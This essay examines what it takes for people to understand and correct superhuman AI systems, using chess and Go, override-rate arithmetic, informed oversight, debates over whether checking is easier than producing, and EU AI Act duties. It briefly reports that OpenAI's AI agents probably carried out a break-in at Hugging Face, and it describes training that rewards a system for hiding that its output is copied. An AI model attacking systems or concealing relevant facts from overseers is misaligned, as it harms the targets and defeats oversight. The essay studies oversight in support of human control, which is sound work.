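# Understanding a superhuman AI well enough to correct it, and well enough to admire it

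## Four grades of understanding an AI system's output

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess since the late 1990s and at the board game Go since 2016, and newer artificial intelligence (AI) systems write mathematical proofs and work out protein structures that specialists had not found. A system is superhuman at a task when it reliably does better than the best people at it, but it can still make gross errors now and then. Understanding its output therefore helps people both learn from the good results and catch the bad ones. Catching bad results is a main purpose of oversight, the standing arrangement by which people monitor a system and can intervene.

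"Understanding" covers several abilities, and a person may have some without the others. A chess fan may see the point of a program's brilliant move once a commentator has explained it and still have no idea what the program will play next. Four abilities matter most here: appreciating a result after the fact, reproducing it, predicting the system's next choice, and spotting its errors before the outcome reveals them. They are easiest to tell apart in games, because a game has a winner and players have ratings.

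### How a game engine arrives at a move

An engine is a program that plays or analyses chess or Go. Many strong engines, including DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), learn by self-play, which means playing against themselves. The program starts with the rules and a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose adjustable numbers start out random. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. As the program plays, a training procedure adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the moves that a longer search rated best. Over millions of games, this can produce superhuman play without learning from human games.

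The search works on a tree of possible continuations, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move. On each walk down the tree, called a visit, the program favours moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. When it reaches a new position, the network supplies an estimate, and the program averages that estimate into the score of every position on the way back to the root. Each visit normally adds one position, so the number of visits to a move is roughly the number of positions the program examined for it. When the visits run out, the program usually plays the move it tried most often. The same network plays far better with thousands of visits than with one, where the program relies on the network's initial output alone, so a claim about what people can do against an engine is hard to interpret without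 the visit count. Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, searches by a different method, and its users count positions directly.

Elo ratings measure players' strength on a single scale. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The top chess engines are several hundred points above the world's best players, but this gap is an estimate because engines mostly play other engines.

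An engine outputs a move, a number for the winning chances and a predicted line of play. It doesn't give a reason in words, so people have to supply the explanation themselves.

### One chess move and four tests

In an invented game, an engine playing Black uses a rook on move 24 to capture a bishop on e3, although a white pawn protects the bishop and takes the rook in return. By the usual count, a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop three, so Black has given up two pawns' worth of material for no visible gain. Twelve moves later, Black's queen and remaining bishop occupy the dark squares beside White's king, and White resigns. The bishop on e3 was the only white piece that could have defended those squares in time, since White's knight was too far away on a4, at the edge of the board.

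A player who goes over the game afterwards and sees this has reached *appreciation*, which means seeing why a result is good after learning that it is good. An examiner can test for it by asking what Black gained by sacrificing the rook, and then which small change to the position would have made the sacrifice fail. One right answer is to put the white knight on f1, where it guards g3 and h2, two of the squares on which the attack depended. A player who repeats that the dark squares were weak, but thinks the sacrifice works just as well against a knight on f1, has learned only a phrase and has not reached appreciation.

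*Reproduction* means producing the same result oneself, or an equally good one, including in similar new situations. The examiner might set twenty new positions, where giving up the rook is right in half and wrong in the rest, and ask the player to choose a move in each without an engine. The player should also have tried a comparable set before studying the game, because a strong player may already have known such sacrifices. The player fails the test by finding the move only in the position from the game, or by giving up the rook in all twenty new ones.

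*Prediction* tests understanding of the engine rather than of the move. The player predicts what the engine will choose in a position the player has not yet seen, and a correct prediction counts even if the engine's move is bad. Many positions are useless for this test because the move is obvious, such as taking an undefended queen, so the test needs positions with several sensible moves. The player's score is then compared with that of an equally strong player who has never studied this engine and writes down his or her own preferred moves. A player who cannot beat that score knows chess but has shown no knowledge of this engine in particular.

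Now suppose the engine gives up its rook when the white knight is on f1. The knight defends g3 and h2, no attack arrives, and Black slowly loses because it has too little material. *Error-spotting* is recognizing that an output is wrong before its consequences show it, so the player has to object at move 24, not at move 40. A fair test mixes good moves with bad ones and counts false alarms as well as catches. Someone who flags eight of ten bad moves and three of thirty good ones can spot errors. Someone who flags all forty catches every bad move but hasn't shown that they can tell bad moves from good ones. If a player flags bad moves no more often than good ones, that refutes the claim that they can spot errors. Correction requires more, since the person must also replace, stop or repair the faulty output so that the result improves.

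### Earlier definitions of understanding

All four tests measure what a person can do, an approach philosophers have defended for understanding in general. Alison Hills argued in 2016 that understanding why something is so takes more than a correct belief about the reason. It also takes command of the connection between reason and result, which includes being able to explain the result, explain similar cases, and draw the conclusion when given the reason. A spectator who has only heard a commentator say "dark squares" has a correct belief about the rook sacrifice but lacks these abilities. The abilities Hills describes closely match appreciation and partly overlap with reproduction. But they concern why the move is good, so someone could have all of them while knowing nothing about the engine that played it.

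Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, also treats understanding as an ability, which people show by controlling a thing and repairing it when it fails, by anticipating how it will behave, and by explaining it. Other things being equal, a person understands a thing better the more of its failures they can repair and the wider the range of circumstances in which they can predict its behavior correctly. Because other things often are not equal, Ylikoski does not equate understanding with prediction.

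Researchers in machine learning have made prediction their standard test. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that their field judged whether a model was understandable by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments with people instead. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. With the chess engine, the person would have to name a change to the position that would make the engine keep its rook.

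Later work gave the second term another meaning. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the counterfactual task is to predict what the model will do on a changed input, and that usage has lasted. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applies it to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. In one example, a model is asked whether a monkey would outlive a human on average, and it explains that a monkey would not because humans live about 80 years. A human judge then decides whether this explanation, together with the original question and answer, entails an answer to an altered question. It plausibly does if the altered question is about an animal that lives a hundred years, but not if it is about what monkeys eat. The researchers set aside the questions for which no answer follows and compute precision on the rest, which is the fraction where the judge's answer matches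 the model's.

A predictor can guess a good deal from general knowledge, so a match may owe little to the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore runs the prediction twice. In the first phase the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question. In the second it also sees the explanation, and any improvement measures what the explanation added. This has the same purpose as comparing the engine's student with a player who has never studied the engine.

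The phrase "regardless of the true output" in Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition separates predicting an output from spotting its errors. A person could predict every move an engine makes, including its blunders, and still believe they are all sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention better identification of errors as a measure of a good explanation, but under a separate heading, on experiments in which experts carry out a real task.

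### Admiration and the swap test

Admiration appears in none of these definitions. People who watch a superhuman system often call its output deep or beautiful, but their admiration shows understanding only if they would not have admired a wrong but plausible output. The engine's reputation, the surprise of the move, the victory that followed and a fluent commentary all encourage admiration, and all can accompany a bad move, though the victory does so only if the opponent blunders later. If an audience saw the rook capture on e3 in the version with the knight on f1, under the same engine's name and with the same respectful commentary, and admired it as warmly as before, then the quality of the move did not cause their admiration.

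The matching test is to swap in a bad output, hold everything else fixed and see whether the admiration disappears. Suppose people admire 90 per cent of good moves and 80 per cent of bad moves that look like them. If a move is equally likely to be either kind, their admiration raises the chance that it is good from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. If they admire only 10 per cent of the bad moves, it raises the chance to 90 per cent.

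Appreciation starts from the knowledge that a result is good, so the examiner has to give the bad output the same label as the good one and tell the person, falsely, that the losing sacrifice won. Someone who really appreciates the sound version will look for the reason it supposedly won and report finding none. They only need to decline to admire the move, since declaring it a mistake would be error-spotting. The examiner also can't warn people that some outputs are fakes, because they would then hunt for faults they would otherwise have ignored.

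The test seems to ask too much, since art experts have fallen for good forgeries without being ignorant of painting, and a grandmaster might admire a sacrifice whose flaw lies nine moves deep. That is a reason to use fakes of varying subtlety. Someone fooled only by the nine-move flaw understands more than someone who admires the sacrifice against a knight on f1. The supply of fakes is a more serious limit, because someone has to know that the bad output is bad. In chess a much longer search will usually settle that, but on an open scientific question perhaps nobody knows, and then nobody can run the test.

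Parts of the idea have precedents. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe an intrusion test in which people must tell a model's true output from a corrupted one, but it tests whether they can recognize what the model produced, not whether the output is good. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how much understanding human overseers must keep, proposes checking clinicians with patient charts that contain planted errors and programmers with planted bugs, both without AI assistance.

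### The illusion of explanatory depth

Ylikoski distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something, and calls the feeling a fallible indicator. His main evidence that it misleads people is a set of experiments involving household objects that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the design. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. According to Ylikoski, they re-rated their initial knowledge after each stage, the ratings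 dropped strongly, and many participants were shocked at their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor report an effect size of d = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation, which other researchers later computed from two of the studies. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests something more specific than general overconfidence.

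Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one’s understanding*, found the same effect in second- and fourth-grade children, and Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Expertise may not protect against it. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field of training but not everyday ones. If that carries over to games, a master's confidence about a chess move needs testing too.

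Some of the drop in ratings may come from a general loss of confidence, and not, as the usual account has it, from people discovering gaps in what they know about the device they tried to explain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and re-rate all six. Ratings fell for the device they had explained, but also clearly fell for the other five. Two further experiments added a comparison group that explained nothing, and trying to explain one thing again lowered ratings of unrelated things. The first rating is also open to doubt. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that people may take the question "How does this work?" to be about operating a device when the experimenter means its inner parts. Both problems count against using self-ratings, whether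 high or low, to measure understanding, and so favour tests of performance.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants had no superhuman source to rely on. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in authority could enlarge the illusion, because people may assume that a source has given them a deep explanation when it has given a shallow one. It also predicts, without measuring the effect, that the illusion will grow as answers from search engines and AI become easier to get. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, assumes that every scientific explanation is incomplete and recommends that scientists use tools such as preregistration to look for what would prove theirs wrong. In the same spirit, each grade here comes with a result that would refute it.

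### Whether the grades form a ladder

The four grades seem to be cumulative, from appreciation at the lowest to error-spotting at the highest, so that anyone who reaches one grade has also reached those below it. This seems partly right. A player who finds the rook sacrifice in new positions, and rejects it where it fails, presumably sees why it works. And someone who cannot see why a good move works seems badly placed to recognize a bad one.

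There are exceptions, however. Someone who has watched a thousand of an engine's games may predict that it will push the pawn at the edge of the board without knowing what the push is for. A grandmaster may find moves as good as the engine's and still predict it poorly, because its choice among nearly equal moves depends on tiny differences in their scores. A club player who is good at spotting simple blunders might catch a gross mistake by an engine whose deeper moves he doesn't understand. Ylikoski allows for such cases when he grants that people can predict or handle a thing without being able to state the principles behind it.

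Lin and colleagues go further and divide the understanding that an overseer needs into verification (finding unsupported steps and contradictions), reconstruction (rebuilding the reasoning without help) and boundary awareness (recognising when a task should not proceed). They argue that strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. If they are right, the grades may be closer to separate abilities than to successive levels, and an overseer may pass or fail each one separately. Their position paper reports no experiment, so it gives a reason to look for this pattern but no evidence that it exists.

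Only studies that test the same people on more than one grade could show whether the grades form a ladder. It would be evidence against a ladder if people who predict a system well often couldn't see why its good choices are good. It would be stronger evidence if some people could predict the system but not spot its errors, while others could spot its errors but not predict it. The answer matters in practice because teaching people to see the point of a system's best work is much easier to arrange than teaching them to catch its mistakes. If the grades form a ladder, the easier lesson is a start on the harder one. Otherwise, people could become very good at explaining a chess engine's best moves and be no better at noticing when it has lost a rook for nothing.

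## What a person needs in order to correct a more capable system

Correcting a system takes four steps: noticing that something is wrong, locating the fault, choosing a better alternative, and acting on it. For example, a chess engine might give up its rook for an attack even though a white knight stands on f1. To correct it, a player has to notice that the sacrifice looks wrong, work out that the knight stops the attack, pick a move that keeps the rook, and enter it before the clock runs out.

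The steps in correcting a chess engine differ in the understanding they require. Noticing a bad move before it does harm is error-spotting. Finding what is wrong with it draws on the same knowledge as appreciation, since a player who knows why a sound sacrifice works can also say what has changed when a similar one fails. Choosing an alternative takes some ability to reproduce the engine's play, though the player only has to improve on the bad move and needn't match the engine's best ones. Acting takes no understanding of chess, only access to the board, permission and time.

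People can sometimes skip a step when correcting a system. An operator can shut a machine down at the first sign of trouble without locating the fault, and a player can give a suspicious position to a second engine instead of finding an alternative themselves. This is one reason people can correct systems whose work they could never do. But shutting a system down also stops whatever it would have done well, and the second engine may share the first one's fault.

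### Before, during and after the system acts

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person's place in an automated process to a gate or a switch. A person is a gate if the system needs their input, such as an approval, to produce a decision, and a switch if the system runs by default but they can veto, change or stop what it does. Someone at a gate who approves everything by habit is not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux therefore count people as overseers only if they are prepared for monitoring the system and in a position both to monitor it and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks.

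A switch can work before the system acts. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for a driver to veto. Someone can still set the sensitivity of the brakes in advance and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves. Doing this well takes prediction, because the person has to say in which situations the system would do harm, though not exactly what it would do in each. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out how demanding that is. Engineers can fix limits in advance for a fuel-injector pump because they know the system and the conditions it will meet. Where the context can change, or nothing bounds what the system may do, Manheim and Homewood think that nobody can design adequate limits, and where limits are incomplete someone has to keep watching. (They reserve the word "control" for measures taken before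 or during operation and use "oversight" mostly for governance and later review. Here oversight covers all of these.)

To correct a system while it acts, a person must spot its errors and reproduce enough of its work to supply a replacement, at whatever pace the system sets. Afterwards, the harm itself may make the error easy to notice, but the error may still be hard to locate. Manheim and Homewood note that an audit of past errors works only if the auditors can establish what happened, and that human reviewers are far from perfect at this. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay by the AI researcher John Wentworth, describes a company where a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive one-off product. When the product fails, a worker who built a backup part still cannot tell whether that part was at fault, because finding out would be a large separate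 project.

| Step | Before the system acts | While it acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Prediction of the situations in which it will go wrong | Error-spotting | No grade, if the harm is plain |
| Locating | Prediction across varied test cases | The knowledge behind appreciation | The same knowledge, plus records of what happened |
| Choosing an alternative | Prediction of what a limit would prevent and what it would cost | Reproduction, or a safe fallback | Reproduction to redo the output, prediction to repair the system |
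| Acting | Power to set limits | Power and time to intervene | Power to reverse the output or repair the system |

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how long the later steps can take. The attack, which is covered in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, seven days after it ended, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. Someone may have noticed something before the disclosure. But OpenAI could not correct the agents for this particular attack until it knew they were its own, and by then the attack was over.

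### When overriding pays

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who flags 90 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the right ones will flag 9 wrong decisions and about 50 right ones, or about 5.5 right decisions for each error caught. Overriding every flagged decision therefore helps only if catching an error does more than 5.5 times as much good as a wrong override does harm.

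If the system improves until it makes 1 error in 1,000, the same reviewer, no less accurate than before, catches 0.9 errors on average and still raises about 50 false alarms. For the overrides to be worthwhile, catching an error must now prevent about 55 times as much harm as a wrong override causes.

In general, let p be the share of decisions that are wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer flags, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer flags. Let S be the average saving from overriding a wrong decision and C the average cost of overriding a right one. Overriding every flag pays if

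p × d × S > (1 − p) × f × C,

or, rearranged,

S / C > (1 − p) × f / (p × d).

When p is small, a tenfold fall in the error rate raises the required ratio about tenfold, unless the reviewer's false alarms also fall. If 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong and the stakes are equal on both sides, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors can flag only about 1 in 1,100 right decisions before the review does more harm than good.

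The saving S also depends on the third step, choosing a better alternative. In the first example, if only half of the reviewer's replacements repair the error and the others are just as bad, each successful repair has to save 11 times the loss from a wrong override, instead of 5.5 times. Failed replacements are a real concern with a more capable system, because the decisions it gets wrong may be hard ones. C, the loss from a wrong override, may also grow, because each needless override loses more the further the system is ahead of the reviewer.

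*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. People may take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect its errors, or achieve what the paper calls synergy. Synergy means correcting bad outputs and leaving good ones alone, reliably enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. If all mistakes are equally harmful, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors can still make the results worse by changing too many good outputs.

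A sensible reviewer doesn't have to override every flagged decision. When a flagged drug dose might kill a patient, overriding it is worth many needless delays, because S is much larger than C. The reviewer can also treat a flag as a reason to look again. If a second reviewer with the same rates examined the flagged decisions from the first example, and made mistakes independently of the first, 8.1 true alarms and about 2.5 false ones would remain. Overriding those decisions would be worthwhile even if catching an error did only a third as much good as a wrong override does harm.

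That calculation is valid only if reviewers make mistakes independently, which may not be true of reviewers who work with the same system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and has gradually come to perceive risk in the system's terms. The clinician can still override an alert, but judges it using ideas that came partly from the system. Baum and Laux call this position precarious because effective oversight requires judgment that is at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny.

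### Predicting the result without predicting the move

Reviewers naturally flag decisions that surprise them, but a more capable system often surprises people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that this surprise is unavoidable and named the resulting state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. His example in *Vingean uncertainty* is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers played far worse, so they could not have foreseen its moves. But they knew that it would try to win, and could be more confident about the result of a game than about the next move.

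Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an onlooker estimates the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The onlooker assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to do far better over the whole game. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something better than the onlooker had seen, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by chance.

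The argument rules out exact prediction, at least without a machine's help, but how often a person predicts a system's choices can still measure how well they understand it. A student who predicts 60 per cent of an engine's choices, when an equally strong player new to the engine predicts 45 per cent, may still play much worse than the engine does. Yudkowsky also allows an exception for very simple, closed domains such as noughts and crosses, where people may already know the best play and no machine can improve on it. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a system may be less competent than people and still be unpredictable to them, merely because it searches among options they find hard to handle. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.)

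To be confident about the result, a person must also believe that the system is competent and that they know its goal. Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to believe both. Yudkowsky adds that people could recognise an alien machine as the work of a superhuman intelligence from its efficient pipes and cables, without knowing what it was for. They could then expect it to work well, but they wouldn't know whether they would like the result, and they would need to know that before deciding to stop it.

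Even with a known goal, this confidence holds only on average. Suppose, using the numbers from the second override example, that one engine move in 1,000 is a blunder, and that 90 per cent of the blunders and 5 per cent of the good moves look odd to an expert. Fewer than 2 in 100 odd-looking moves are blunders. Yudkowsky's advice to assume that the machine has seen something is therefore right for about 98 in 100 odd-looking moves, but it doesn't help the expert identify the other two. To correct the engine, a person needs some sign of a bad move other than surprise, such as a reason why a particular sacrifice fails.

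The argument does let an overseer infer that something has probably gone wrong when a machine that ought to be winning is plainly losing. But the overseer can infer this only once the consequences have begun to show, and noticing them isn't the same as spotting the error. Before the system acts, the overseer has to judge its design instead. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to agents that build other agents, where the builder has to approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do.

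### Access to what the system knows

Yudkowsky's onlooker is weaker than the machine. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, noticed that even an overseer who is more capable than a system can misjudge its work if the overseer lacks information the system has. Suppose a system is asked to paint an original picture and hands in a copy of an obscure one. The overseer sees a good painting. The information that it is a copy is somewhere in the system's workings, but the overseer would have to search all the world's paintings to find that out.

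Christiano's proposed remedy is informed oversight, in which the overseer has access to any information the system has that is relevant to the quality of its output. This requires less than understanding everything the system does. A person who learns that a painting is a copy can reject it without knowing how the system mixed its colours. But giving the overseer the same raw data may not be enough, since the system may have drawn conclusions from it that the overseer hasn't.

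One way to provide the missing facts is to let the overseer see the system's thought processes as well as its action. The encyclopedia entry *informed oversight* argues that the overseer would then need to understand something about how the system's mind is built, and that a solution with weaker assumptions would be preferable. An overseer can't use a record of a million internal numbers without knowing which of them stand for "this is a copy".

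Another way is to have the system explain itself. Christiano raised the possibility of training a system to choose an action and an explanation together, with a reward that adds the overseer's rating of the action to a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this scheme can fail when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the copied painting earns 9 points if the overseer takes it for an original and 2 points if they know the truth, while an honest explanation earns a bonus of 3. The system then gets 5 points for explaining honestly and 9 for staying silent, so training favours silence. A bonus above 7 would reverse this, but whoever sets the bonus doesn't know in advance how far the truth will lower the rating in each case.

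Christiano's argument implies that someone with the relevant facts may spot an error in a painting that a far better painter would miss without them. The overseer must still be able to use the facts, which may be hard if the system knows many of them and their importance depends on how they combine.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many people hope that overseers can manage with less skill than the system because checking an answer is easier than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* adds sudoku puzzles, which take long to solve but almost no time to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but which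 anyone can quickly try out.

Such checks are a form of verification, which shows that an output is right without necessarily explaining why. The person who multiplies the two primes needs a reliable way to multiply, but none of the four grades of understanding. Programs that check formal mathematical proofs line by line do a similar kind of verification.

The hope extends to work that people cannot easily check unaided. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike concedes that people would struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. Debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a human judge, relies on a similar hope.

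Wentworth objects that the famous examples come from a biased selection. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the intuition that checking is easier than producing to NP, roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe, without proof, that some of these problems are hard to solve. Examples drawn from NP will make checking look easier than producing because the class is defined by easy checking. As a counterexample, Wentworth gives the problem of writing a computer program that eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

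Commenters on the post replied that a checker need not accept every program. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and gets one too complicated to judge, can ask for a simpler one. That works as long as an acceptable simple version exists. But in terms of the override inequality, a checker who rejects everything they can't follow has a high false-alarm rate, and the outputs they reject from a superhuman system may include its best.

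Another comment reverses the factoring example. It is easy to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes by choosing two primes and multiplying them. Checking that a given large number has this form is very hard, because it means factoring the number. But if the producer also hands over the two primes, the check becomes easy. The difficulty of the check depends on whether the checker gets what the producer knows, so in this case meeting Christiano's demand for access to the system's knowledge would also fulfil the hope for easy checking.

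The harder part of Wentworth's objection concerns faults that nobody thinks to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he predicts that if he deeply researched a random household object, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers who don't know about these faults can't check for them, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to have the same trouble. The household evidence is weak because it is only a prediction, which he grants would be costly to test. One commenter reports the opposite experience, saying their research into popular products mostly reveals good ideas they hadn't known about.

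Much of the dispute is about how many errors an overseer can safely miss. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. His critics answer that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching each fault, and that a correct claim about a security hole is usually easy to confirm, as Leike says of bugs. Another commenter objects that confirming one bug after another never establishes that none are left. Suppose a program contains 20 serious faults and reviewers have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one. They will find 18 on average, but they have only about a 12 per cent chance of finding all 20. Finding 18 may be fine for an ordinary website, but not for a system where a single remaining fault would be a disaster. An adversary makes the problem harder, because the defender has to search everywhere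 for a fault that the attacker needs to hide only once.

The slogan is therefore sound when people can state what a good output is and test for it. It is much weaker when the test depends on knowing what could go wrong, because spotting errors may then take nearly as much knowledge as doing the work.

### A minimum of understanding

Lin and colleagues try to specify how much an overseer must know with their Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding of a task that a person must retain for oversight to remain meaningful. A person with less understanding can still click "approve", but without providing meaningful oversight. Above the threshold, a person can maintain a working mental model of the task and use it for the three capacities described earlier: verification, reconstruction and recognising when a task should not proceed. Lin and colleagues set the threshold separately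 for each domain, role and way of using the system.

The paper states that the threshold doesn't require full reconstruction of the system's reasoning. Yet its list of capacities includes rebuilding the chain of reasoning when the system fails, and a later passage makes oversight depend on the person's ability to replicate that reasoning. The paper's examples suggest a way to reconcile these claims. A software developer needn't remember a programming language's syntax, but must be able to reason about the conditions that must always hold, the ways the program could fail and the purpose of its design. A doctor needn't diagnose every patient without AI, but must be able to list possible diagnoses, spot contradictions and recognise when to pass a case on. On this reading, the overseer reconstructs how the parts of the task fit together, but may ignore how the system reached its answer. In terms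 of the four grades, the threshold then requires error-spotting and a rough kind of reproduction, while predicting the system hardly matters.

Even so, Lin and colleagues' requirement that the overseer have all three capacities looks too strict for some tasks. A person can check a factorisation by multiplying the two primes, without reconstructing anything. The requirement is more plausible where no complete check exists and the overseer may face a kind of failure that nobody has foreseen.

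Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse at the threshold rather than decline in step with understanding. They illustrate this with a schematic diagram but present no measurements of a collapse. The override inequality supports a weaker claim. Take again 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and suppose that catching an error does ten times as much good as a wrong override does harm. A reviewer who overrides every flagged decision does net good when catching 90 per cent of the errors, less at 70 per cent, and net harm below 49.5 per cent. The benefit shrinks gradually and becomes a loss at a definite point, which the reviewer can pass without any visible sign.

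A reliable system may weaken people's ability to correct it. Lin and colleagues argue that when failures are rare, overseers get less practice in finding and correcting them, and a decline in their ability is harder to notice. They therefore want institutions to repeat unaided tests periodically, including tests with planted errors. If the people in charge cannot meet the threshold, they recommend that institutions redesign the interaction, change the human role or hand responsibility to a team that can meet it. For a strongly superhuman system, such a team may not exist, in which case the remaining option is to restrict what the system may do.

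### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, summarises Article 14 in a paper on liability. According to Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, overseers must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can do and where its limits lie
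- remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

Understanding the system's limits is close to predicting, in general terms, where it will do badly. The power to override outputs is of little use to a person who can't spot which ones are wrong. Nothing on this list requires a person to reproduce the system's work or appreciate its best results. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

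Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with an older rule in the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation might seem to satisfy the older rule by having someone approve each decision, even if that person never thinks about it. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and they argue that a well-prepared person who can stop the system may protect people better than someone who approves each decision perfunctorily. Bauer reports a similar stance in the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which adding a person who cannot overturn the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class.

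Authorities will find it hard to tell whether an overseer has the required abilities. Bauer notes that they can observe procedure, such as who received the task and what training they had, but that this is a poor guide to ability. He cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5 per cent were due to automation bias. This figure doesn't measure how often the clinicians went wrong, but it suggests that medical training alone won't ensure the first step of correction.

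Sterz, Baum and colleagues set out broader conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). An effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, and suitable access to the facts of the situation. Gaube and colleagues draw on this when they say that intervention depends on both understanding that action is necessary and having the control to carry it out. Sterz and colleagues also require self-control and intentions that fit the role, which none of the four grades of understanding guarantees. A reviewer may spot an error, know the remedy and have a working stop button, but still let the output through because they are exhausted or their employer pays them by the number of cases they clear.

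The oversight duties do not yet apply to most of the systems they cover. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit, education and the courts, but an amending regulation postponed that to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under the EU's product-safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. Bauer argues that until late 2027, private contracts, if anything, will determine whether the person overseeing a system could really intervene.

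## Move 37 and what Go professionals learned from AI

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo, an engine built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth became famous. Soon after the match, professionals could study at home with engines that no person could beat, and the records of their games allow a better test of what they learned than the commentary on either move.

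### Move 37

AlphaGo, as Black, played a shoulder hit on the right side of the board, placing its stone diagonally next to one of Lee's and closer to the centre. Players usually make this move on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The traditional objection is that this lets the opponent build solid territory underneath. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator said he thought it was an original move, and double-checked his screens for a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, found the move odd at first, then repeatedly called it beautiful.

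Admiring explanations appeared the same day. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, connected the shoulder hit with move 15, a small threat that professionals usually save for much later and never make without first extending along the bottom edge. In his account, move 37 helped make the sequence work, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a diary of the match, quotes the American commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan (the top professional rank), on the "great beauty" of the opening. The Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* reports that Lee said he had never felt ahead and that AlphaGo had played a near-perfect game.

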